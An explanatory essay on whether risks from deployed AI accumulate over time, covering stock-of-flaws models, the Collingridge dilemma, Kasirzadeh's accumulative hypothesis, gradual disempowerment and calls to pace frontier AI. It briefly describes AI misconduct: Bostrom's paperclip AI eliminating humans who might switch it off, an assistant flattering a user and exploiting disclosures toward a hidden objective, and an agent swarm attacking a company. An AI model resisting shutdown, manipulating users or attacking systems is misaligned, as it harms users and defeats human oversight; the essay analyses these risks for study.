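# Do the risks of deployed AI build up over time, and how urgently must institutions respond?

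## How risk from a deployed technology can build up

A deployed AI system is one in real use, rather than in development or testing. Its faults affect real people, and people start to arrange their work around it. Researchers disagree about how the risk changes over time. Some think that unrepaired flaws, lost skills and dependence build up with each year of use until something fails. Under the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, for example, many smaller AI harms can weaken society until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse. Others expect firms, courts and regulators to find and repair the faults, as they have with many earlier technologies. Researchers also disagree about whether a measure that would work today would still work if governments adopted it five years from now.

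Whether risk accumulates and how urgently institutions must respond are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Accumulation means growth over time in the stock of risk, the set of conditions present at a given moment that can produce harm later. It happens when new sources of harm arrive faster than people remove old ones. Urgency depends on the window for action, the period in which a given measure is still feasible and would still work. A remedy can stay available for decades while a risk grows, or become unavailable even though the risk has not changed.

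### Repeated exposure

Some dangers seem to grow only because people face them repeatedly. The hazard rate is the chance that a harmful event happens in a given period, if it has not happened before. Suppose the hazard rate stays at 1% a year, so the fiftieth year is no more dangerous than the first. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The chance of at least one event in ten years is therefore about 9.6%. Over fifty years it is just under 40%.

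The danger itself can also grow. If the hazard rate doubles every year, from 1% in the first year to 16% in the fifth, the chance of at least one event in those five years is 28%, compared with 4.9% at a constant 1%.

A long list of accidents is weak evidence that risk is building up, since even a constant hazard rate will produce one given enough years. A rising yearly count is better evidence, but the risk to a whole country can grow while the risk to each user stays the same. If ten times as many hospitals adopt a diagnostic tool that fails at each of them once a century on average, the country will have ten times as many failures a year, but no single hospital will be in more danger than the first adopter was.

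### A stock of flaws

The simplest model of accumulation fits on one line:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)·S(t) + a(t)

S(t) is the stock at the start of year t, a(t) is the amount added during the year, and d is the share of the existing stock that people remove during the year. In an invented example, a company's software gains 100 new flaws a year and its engineers remove half of the existing stock each year. Starting from zero, the stock rises to 100, 150, 175 and about 188, then levels off near 200, because removing half of 200 flaws offsets the 100 added. With constant additions, the stock always settles at a divided by d. If the engineers removed only a tenth each year, it would still level off, but at 1,000.

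Once the number of flaws stops changing, the hazard rate is constant again. If each flaw has a one in 20,000 chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, 200 flaws produce a hazard rate of about 1% a year.

Things go differently when the additions themselves grow. Let them start at 100 and double every year:

| Stock after | 100 added a year, half removed | Additions double, half removed | Additions double, nine tenths removed |
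|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 years | 150 | 250 | 210 |
| 3 years | 175 | 525 | 421 |
| 4 years | 188 | 1,063 | 842 |
| 5 years | 194 | 2,131 | 1,684 |
| 6 years | 197 | 4,266 | 3,368 |

If the number of new flaws doubles each year and engineers remove a constant share of the existing stock, the stock eventually doubles each year too, whatever that share is. Raising the share from half to nine tenths lowers the stock by about a fifth, which delays its reaching any given level by roughly four months. Even if engineers cleared the whole inherited stock every year, the latest year's flaws would remain, and their number would keep doubling. Stopping the growth would require adding fewer new flaws, for example through more careful work before release or slower deployment.

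Assuming that the company removes a constant share of flaws is generous, because its repair capacity must then grow with the number of flaws. Removing half of 200 flaws takes 100 repairs, but removing half of 4,266 takes more than 2,000. A company that can fix only 80 flaws a year while 100 arrive will see its backlog rise by 20 every year, even if new flaws never arrive any faster. A regulator might also overestimate d by counting displaced harm as removed. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that regulation of AI often pushes harm out of the supervised area into places where fewer people are watching. The working paper offers no measurements, only reasoning, so it gives a reason to check the figure for d but doesn't show how far off it might be.

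### Harms that interact, thresholds and lost fallbacks

In the model, every flaw is independent, but harms can reinforce one another. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) describe one such feedback loop in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. AI outputs increasingly end up in public datasets, and developers train new models on those datasets, so the errors and biases of one generation could pass into the next and compound.

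In the stock model, a loop like this makes the additions depend on the stock. Suppose 100 flaws still arrive each year and half the stock is still removed. If every 100 existing flaws also produce 30 new ones a year, the stock settles at 500 instead of 200. If they produce 60, it never settles. A loop therefore makes the stock grow without limit only if it adds flaws at least as fast as repairs remove them. The evidence from model training is mixed on this point. Kolt and colleagues report that machine-made training data degrades models in some circumstances, but also that such data was central to building reasoning models like DeepSeek R1.

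Risk can also build up gradually while the harm comes all at once. A network that can survive ten simultaneous faults works equally well with two or nine, so its past service gives little warning that an eleventh could bring it down. The failure can then affect other networks. In a standard example, a power cut takes down internet equipment, which causes further power cuts, and the damage can spread into telecommunications.

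Kolt and colleagues see a similar weakness in AI because many applications share the same foundation model, a large general model that other firms adapt. Suppose a hundred hospitals each run a separate system with a 1% yearly chance of failure. On average, one hospital's system fails each year, and neighbouring hospitals can take its patients. If all hundred hospitals use a single model with the same failure rate, the average is still one hospital a year, but there is now a 1% chance each year that all of them fail together.

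Dependence on a technology can raise the risk even if the technology doesn't change. Suppose an automated system breaks down in 1% of years, and staff who know the manual method fail to cover for it 5% of the time. The chance of a breakdown that nobody covers is then 0.05% a year. If the staff forget the method, or the employer stops hiring people who know it, that chance rises to 1%, twenty times as high, while the system's own reliability figures stay the same.

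### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is a common explanation for why a society lets risk build up when it could have acted sooner. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The later obstacle is entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes hard to change because people, firms and laws have come to depend on it.

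Collingridge made the idea of entrenchment fairly precise by defining the control cost of a decision as what it takes to apply a remedy if the decision turns out to be a mistake. According to Genus and Stirling, he associated high control costs with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, and found these features in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also described how dependence can reinforce itself. Energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, customers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, and the rise in demand appears to show that the planners were right.

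He did not think the dilemma hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out in applying it to AI. His advice was to prefer technologies that forgive error. That means many small units over a few huge ones, low fixed costs where nobody knows what a correction would cost, and more than one option in working order, so that a mistake is quick to discover and cheap to undo. (The hospital that keeps up its manual method is following this advice.)

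Later writers have doubted that the dilemma is as general as it sounds. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question three assumptions behind it, about timing, knowledge and power. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, draws on the historical record, mainly of environmental and safety regulation, to argue that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. For example, a new engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators can know a good deal about the risk while the engine is still new.

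That objection does not help AI much. Parson lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, whose dangers depend heavily on how people use them and whose boundaries are so unclear that a rule can easily cover the wrong things. Parson also counts late controls that catch up as a success only if the environment under strain does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

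Governments deciding when to act face a trade-off. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, says that early action is easy but uncertain, while delay makes the risks clearer but more expensive to address. It adds that early attempts to regulate cyber activities sometimes overreached.

Kolt and colleagues make the stronger claim that the case for forceful intervention may weaken over time even as the evidence improves. They draw an analogy with a pandemic, in which closing a border does the most good before anyone is sure how bad the disease is. Once the disease has spread widely, the same closure may achieve very little, even with excellent data to support it. Whether harms from AI spread this way is an empirical question that the analogy can't settle.

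### Momentum and pace

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification between 1880 and 1930, the historian Thomas Hughes called the inertia that a large technology acquires once it is in wide use "technological momentum". *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that by then engineers have learned specialised ways of working, manufacturers have built factories for specialised parts, and investors have sunk their fortunes in the equipment. Government agencies, professional societies and schools add to the inertia. Each of these groups would lose something if the technology changed, which is enough to make change hard even if none of them objects to it on principle.

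Hughes thought that politics helps shape the course of a technology, as his account of London shows. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how London in the early twentieth century had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, while Chicago ran one consolidated system at low cost. The difference was due to legislation rather than to British engineers or physics. Parliament had been passing laws on electricity supply since 1882, and these kept the utilities inside the boundaries of old local authorities, some of them medieval in origin. Regulation was therefore part of what had become hard to change in London. Early rules can entrench a bad arrangement, which complicates the simple lesson one might take from Collingridge that governments should act early.

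The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law governing it. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, Thierer (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as little more than a restatement of this gap, with more emphasis on its social causes and a built-in preference for early control.

Law falling behind a technology and the technology becoming hard to control seem to be separate problems. A technology that stopped changing long ago can still be hard to control because it is very expensive to replace, even though lawmakers have had time to catch up. A product that changes every month can outpace the law while it is still easy to control, because nobody depends on it yet. Generative AI may have both problems at once. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites work finding that its rollout outpaced policy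 and that many of the risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

The gap also consists of several delays. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which covers AI in robots and other physical machines, describes a possible timeline in which deployment comes first, and visibility, institutional response and distributional adjustment (help for those who lose out) follow after different delays. The disruption may be slow to become visible because embodied AI takes over tasks within jobs, whereas earlier automation took over whole jobs or stages of production. Faster rule-making would not help a government whose statistics do not capture the change. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, favours soft law, meaning standards and codes of conduct without direct legal force. Soft law is quick to write, but firms can ignore it, and Marchant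 concedes that it is far from perfect.

### Accumulation against urgency

Since a risk may or may not grow, and a remedy may or may not expire, there are four combinations:

| | The window stays open | The window closes |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk accumulates** | A firm's backlog of known software flaws grows every year, but the firm controls every copy and can patch them all later. | Staff lose the skill of doing by hand what an AI system now does, and the last people able to teach it retire. |
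| **Risk does not accumulate** | A service has a steady 1% yearly chance of a serious outage, and its operator can install a backup in any year. | A developer publishes one open-weight model with dangerous biological capabilities, and nobody can recall the copies. |

The firm with the backlog may well be careless, and its customers' risk rises for as long as it waits. The delay allows harm, which can be serious, but the patch will work as well next year as it does now. Waiting may even have some value, which economists call option value, because the firm can make its choice once more is known.

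An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so anyone can copy and keep them. In the stock model, its release is a single addition with a removal share of zero, so the stock rises once and then stays level. Someone watching for a rising trend would see no further increase after the release, but any decision to withhold the model had to be made before publication.

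BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a policy institute's summary of the international report of that name, states that 23% of the highest-performing AI tools used in biology have high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% are fully open-source, which is about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards. The misuse ratings describe what the tools could do, not harm they have caused. The time left to act depends on the measure. It is too late to withhold the dangerous tools already in circulation, but companies that sell synthetic DNA can still check who is ordering what.

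## The view that small harms add up to systemic failure

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that ordinary harms from AI could combine into an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Most deployed AI systems are not dangerous on their own in the way that a tool that could help someone design a pathogen is. A chatbot that flatters its users or a hiring tool that misjudges some applicants does limited harm. Researchers have usually treated such harms as ethical problems, separate from existential risk, and Kasirzadeh considers this separation a mistake.

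### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh opposes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the view that an existential catastrophe would be one abrupt event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom such a catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In the usual version, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) pursues a goal that is incompatible with human survival. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over resources to make more of them and gets rid of the humans who might switch it off.

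In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms wear down society's resilience (its capacity to absorb harm, recover and adjust) before a triggering event, and no superintelligence is needed. She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does serious and possibly irreversible damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, has since adopted both of her terms.

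Evidence that AI is damaging institutions would support only part of this hypothesis. Societies usually recover from disasters, so Kasirzadeh also needs to explain why they would not recover after the trigger.

### From a local fault to a collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another, to explain how small harms could grow. First, a local disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model, spreads to whatever depends on that model. She expects ordinary AI systems to affect particular clusters of institutions, whereas a superintelligence would reach almost everything at once. Disruptions from different clusters then amplify each other, for example when one system builds on another's flawed output. As the damage mounts, society gets worse at correcting mistakes, so each new disturbance does more harm than it would have earlier.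 Eventually, a fairly modest shock can push the whole system past a threshold.

She focuses on the economy, politics and the military. In one of her political examples, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, in a loop that weakens democratic institutions.

The loss of self-correction is what turns a growing problem into an irreversible one. In the stock model, engineers removed a constant share d of the existing flaws each year. Suppose instead that d falls as the stock rises, because overloaded engineers, courts and regulators cope less well. Let it start at a half and shrink steadily to zero at 1,000 flaws:

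d = 0.5 × (1 − S/1,000)

With 100 new flaws a year, the stock now settles at about 276, compared with 200 when d stayed at a half. But if a shock lifts the stock above about 724, repairs never catch up again.

The stock can also run away without any shock. Under this formula engineers can never remove more than 125 flaws in a year, however large the stock. If 150 arrive each year, the stock develops like this:

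| Year | Stock at end of year | Increase during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 379 | 38 |
| 10 | 518 | 25 |
| 15 | 659 | 33 |
| 20 | 954 | 91 |

The yearly increase shrinks for ten years and then grows. During the first ten years, an observer could reasonably conclude that the problem was levelling off, so a slowing trend is weak reassurance if the capacity for repair is also declining.

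The numbers are invented, and they show only that the hypothesis is coherent. Kasirzadeh offers no measurements to show whether d actually falls as AI harms mount.

### The 2040 scenario

She offers a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "The perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. The details of the story illustrate the hypothesis but are not evidence for it.

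In one scenario, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life by 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household appliances and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the mass surveillance once typical of authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because they assume they are being watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. US-led and China-centred blocs run separate technological and financial systems. Privacy breaches are routine, and AI profiling treats some groups unfairly.

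Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable. Riots break out among people who no longer trust what they read or who governs them, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

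The scenario makes the mechanism easy to picture. A prosperous and trusting world would probably repair its grids after such an attack, but the world in the scenario can't. However, Kasirzadeh claims that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, and a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is large enough that it might cause a catastrophe in a healthy society too. She treats the attack as the culmination of years of escalating cyber threats, so accumulation partly explains the attack itself. Still, the scenario doesn't separate the damage caused by long-term weakness from the damage caused by an enormous shock.

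### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to existential catastrophe that doesn't require anything to break down. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as through voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. People rarely notice how much this need protects them because it has always existed.

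The economy needs people to work, and they spend their wages on what it produces. Workers earn about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Businesses supply coffee because people want it and have earned the money to buy it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over that judgement too. Firms that kept humans in charge would then lose business to firms that didn't. People would also stop training for work they expected to lose, which would speed up their replacement.

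They illustrate the change with a simple model in which the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages in the early years are weak evidence of where wages will end up.

Culture has depended on people in a different way, because beliefs and practices need human hosts. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful an ideology could become. AI systems that create and spread ideas themselves would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies'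 models. They say the actual harm has been small.

The state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its administration and serve as soldiers and police. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks being overthrown. AI could supply tax revenue, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and could help draft and interpret laws. The best historical evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from resources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxpayers, and their citizens tend to have less say. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one, so existing institutions may matter a good deal.

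Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution can be relied on to correct another. If AI took people's jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Letting the state protect people from harmful AI content would give it power over what they read. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades.

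Kulveit returns to this point in his February 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He writes that experts on one system often assume another will solve the problem, although the same declining need for people weakens all the systems at once. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further by treating culture as the starting point, since people's values guide how they run both the economy and the state.

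At the end of this process, people might be unable to afford land, energy or food. Or they might live comfortably in a growing economy with low crime but have no influence over where their society is going. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of getting it back.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires a trigger and a collapse, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires neither. The two are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, then illustrates it with Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. A decade of stable growth would be evidence against Kasirzadeh's picture of a destabilised economy, but gradual disempowerment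 might look just like that to the people living through it. The remedies also differ, since backup power and better-defended grids would make a collapse less likely but would not help people whose economy runs smoothly without needing them.

Gradual disempowerment also connects accumulation to urgency, because people would be losing the forms of influence they normally use to reverse a bad trend, such as voting, striking or withholding taxes. Kulveit and colleagues believe that it is still possible to intervene, but they don't say for how long, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They quote a personal estimate that the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave in 2024, of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

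### Accumulation in everyday conversations

In their October 2026 position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu look for accumulation on a much smaller scale, in one person's repeated conversations with an AI assistant. They imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, however, the assistant keeps endorsing the user's account and learns which explanations the user accepts. The user may find it increasingly hard to consider any other account. Li and colleagues state that the scenario is illustrative, "not evidence that such a trajectory occurs in every system".

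Li and colleagues' longer case combines sycophancy (undue agreement), manipulation and loss of privacy. Agreeable replies encourage the user to come back and disclose more. If the system stores those disclosures, it could later use them to exploit the user's worries and steer the user towards a hidden objective. The paper cites research on parts of this process but says that the studies do not establish the whole process. It also cites findings that AI companions can briefly reduce loneliness, so repeated use isn't necessarily harmful.

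Li and colleagues' main practical point is that a system can pass every test of its individual answers while nobody knows what months of use do to people. Developers can copy a dangerous answer, inspect it and assign someone to fix it, but a user's slow loss of confidence in other people leaves no such record. Even if researchers noticed it, they would have trouble finding the cause, because people who are already isolated may turn to chatbots more. Li and colleagues recommend studies that follow users over time. They add that the difficulty of detecting a harm does not show whether it exists.

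None of this amounts to systemic failure, since many users with slightly worse judgement would not necessarily weaken a court or a parliament. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, connects individual harms to systemic failure only under two conditions, both of which would need evidence. Economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values if teams of people and AI produced work that reflected those values less well, and if those teams still outcompeted people working alone.

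### Could a society recover?

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. The historical objection is that civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that those civilisations were far less connected than the modern world. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere, and a modern collapse could spread in the same way.

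Kasirzadeh's reply explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example, because the world recovered from it, and the connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines. A better argument would be that a ruined region can often draw on food, trade and knowledge from places that still function, and a global collapse might leave no such places. Her scenario suggests this, because its governments become too preoccupied to help one another. Even then, a slow and painful recovery seems at least as likely as no recovery.

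She also allows for a weaker version of her view, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential. Her reasoning supports this version much better, and such a catastrophe would still be alarming.

### Could anyone test the hypothesis?

The other objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, since nobody could track how thousands of small disruptions interact. Kasirzadeh responds that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI affects society and gives governments a reason to build systems that monitor thresholds and early signs of instability.

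This answer is incomplete because she doesn't say where the thresholds lie or how to recognise that one is close. She also allows for local recoveries while overall fragility increases. That is realistic, but it means that a good or bad year is only weak evidence for or against her hypothesis. If almost any sequence of events is compatible with it, governments can't use monitoring to decide when to act.

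They could measure how quickly institutions recover from similar shocks. In the version of the stock model where repair gets harder as flaws accumulate, 100 new flaws a year produce a stable stock of about 276, and a small disturbance shrinks by about 22% a year. With 120 new flaws a year, the stock still settles, at 400, but a disturbance shrinks by only 10% a year. Slower recovery would therefore be a warning sign even while the stock looked steady. Kasirzadeh cites research on warning signals of this general kind in other complex systems and treats finding them for AI as an open problem.

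She also calls for computer simulations of how AI risks feed into one another. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published simulation of her hypothesis or of gradual disempowerment across a whole society. The closest formal work, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), models a single person who takes advice from an AI whose influence changes as they interact. It measures disempowerment as, roughly, the value the person could have secured alone minus the value they can expect to end up with, judged by their original goals. As the AI's influence grows, the person can secure less by their own choices, even though their goals stay the same. The model leaves out cases in which the AI changes what the person wants, which are the subject of much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture.

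### Protest, conflict and reform

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (August 2026) criticises the two accounts on sociological grounds. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only reinforcing feedback, in which harm leads to more harm, and leave out how people notice what is happening to them, organise and change its course.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which people destroyed threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people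 who have lost work or autonomy to it.

He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because political systems differ. The European Union, with its stronger social protection, might absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere, and China's government could control deployment more tightly.

A warning about dangerous AI could prevent the outcome it predicts if enough people believe it and their reaction redirects AI development before such an AI arrives. Jedlička calls this change of direction a "social singularity".

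In the stock model, his proposal in effect makes d rise with the stock, because visible harm provokes reform. Suppose 100 flaws arrive each year and d starts at 0.5 but rises by 0.1 for every 100 flaws in the stock. The stock then settles at about 153, below the 200 it reached with a constant d and far below the 276 it reached when repair got harder. Much of the dispute is over whether mounting harm strengthens or weakens the capacity to repair it.

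The charge that the two accounts contain only reinforcing feedback is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh mentions local recoveries and asks when corrective feedback would stop containing a growing problem. Her 2040 scenario includes protests and riots, though they begin only after the blackouts and make things worse. Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes. They also give a reason to expect protest to fail: a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. But Jedlička is right that neither account examines how resistance might succeed or how strong it would have to be.

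His historical evidence is inconclusive. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, as studios still needed the Hollywood writers. The premise of gradual disempowerment is that this need for people declines, so past protests may be a poor guide to what people could achieve once AI had taken over most of the work.

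Conflict can also do damage. A wave of protest might produce better laws, but it might equally be the trigger that Kasirzadeh describes. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He has good reason to say that the future will be less smooth than these accounts suggest, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer.

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and his co-authors appear to have published a reply. Kulveit's essay on shell games came out eighteen months before the critique and deals with a different objection, but part of it also applies here. If protest works because institutions need people, it weakens for the same reason that wages and votes do. Jedlička grants that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. How much people could still change by then would depend on how much firms and governments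 already relied on AI.

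## The view that control gets harder the longer governments wait

Many of the people who want governments to act on AI now do not claim that today's systems are already doing great damage. They claim that governments will lose some of their best options by waiting. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems with dangerous capabilities are coming soon.
2. Some measures against them work only if governments take them early.
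3. Those measures take time to build.
4. Therefore, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will lose the chance to use them.

This argument is about how much time governments have to act, and it doesn't depend on risk accumulating. If a measure will stop working in four years and takes three years to put in place, a government has one year to start, whatever it knows by then. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

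If dangerous systems were one year away, a law that takes three years would come too late, and governments would do better to look for measures that take weeks. So although a very short deadline makes it more important to act quickly, it weakens the case for ordinary legislation. Amodei seems to accept this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time, so AI companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime.

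The second premise combines several claims, because a limit on who may use a model could stop working long before a limit on chip sales does. People who accept the argument also use it to support quite different policies.

### A slowdown, binding rules or a halt

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for a slowdown for two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked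 computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. He believes that spending even an extra year or two on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

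Amodei also says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to doing human psychology with bacteria. So on his account, a slowdown can come too early as well as too late, and the period when one would be useful began only recently.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out two months before his essay and makes a smaller request. Its signatories, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They want the world to have the option of slowing down, which they say it currently lacks, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that no company or country will do so alone because its rivals would overtake it.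 One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. OpenAI itself says only, in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

By November Amodei was also asking for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a general requirement to pace the frontier. The proposal would let the government block a model that failed its safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

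The Centre for Future Generations says the window for shaping AI's effects is "rapidly narrowing", but mostly wants governments to become more competent. It asks for technical experts throughout the civil service, rules that officials can revise quickly, and better forecasting. It even suggests that the AI Act may have come too soon and could commit Europe to rules that don't suit the way AI develops, much as early laws did with London's electricity supply.

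Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, have supported more than one of these positions. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), they and more than twenty co-authors urged governments to build the capacity to license very capable models and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. In October 2025 both signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

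Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that it will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Still, a ban on superintelligence is the clearest case of a measure that has to come early, because there would be little point in adopting it once superintelligence had been built. This timing argument does not settle whether a ban could be enforced.

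### Restricting who has a capability

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set out an early version of the claim that limits on AI become less effective over time. They distinguish measures that change what AI systems can do or who can use them from measures that reduce the harm once a capability has spread. They expect the first kind to become less feasible because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

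If training costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in four years. A rule that covered everyone able to build such a model would apply to a handful of companies at first, and later to many small firms and universities. Mosaic's figure was a sales claim about one model, so the exact rate is doubtful, but training costs are clearly falling.

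Safeguards on individual models can fail as well. Bernardi and colleagues point out that some developers release models without any, and that a small team with a model's weights (its trained parameters) can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Weights can also leak. Meta gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and within a week its weights were on the internet.

Since then, researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier (the most capable models at the time). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap at between 5 and 22 months in late 2024, depending on the test, and at about three months on average in October 2025. In May 2026, it estimated about four months. These estimates used different methods, so they don't establish a clear trend, but they give little reason to think that closed models are extending their lead.

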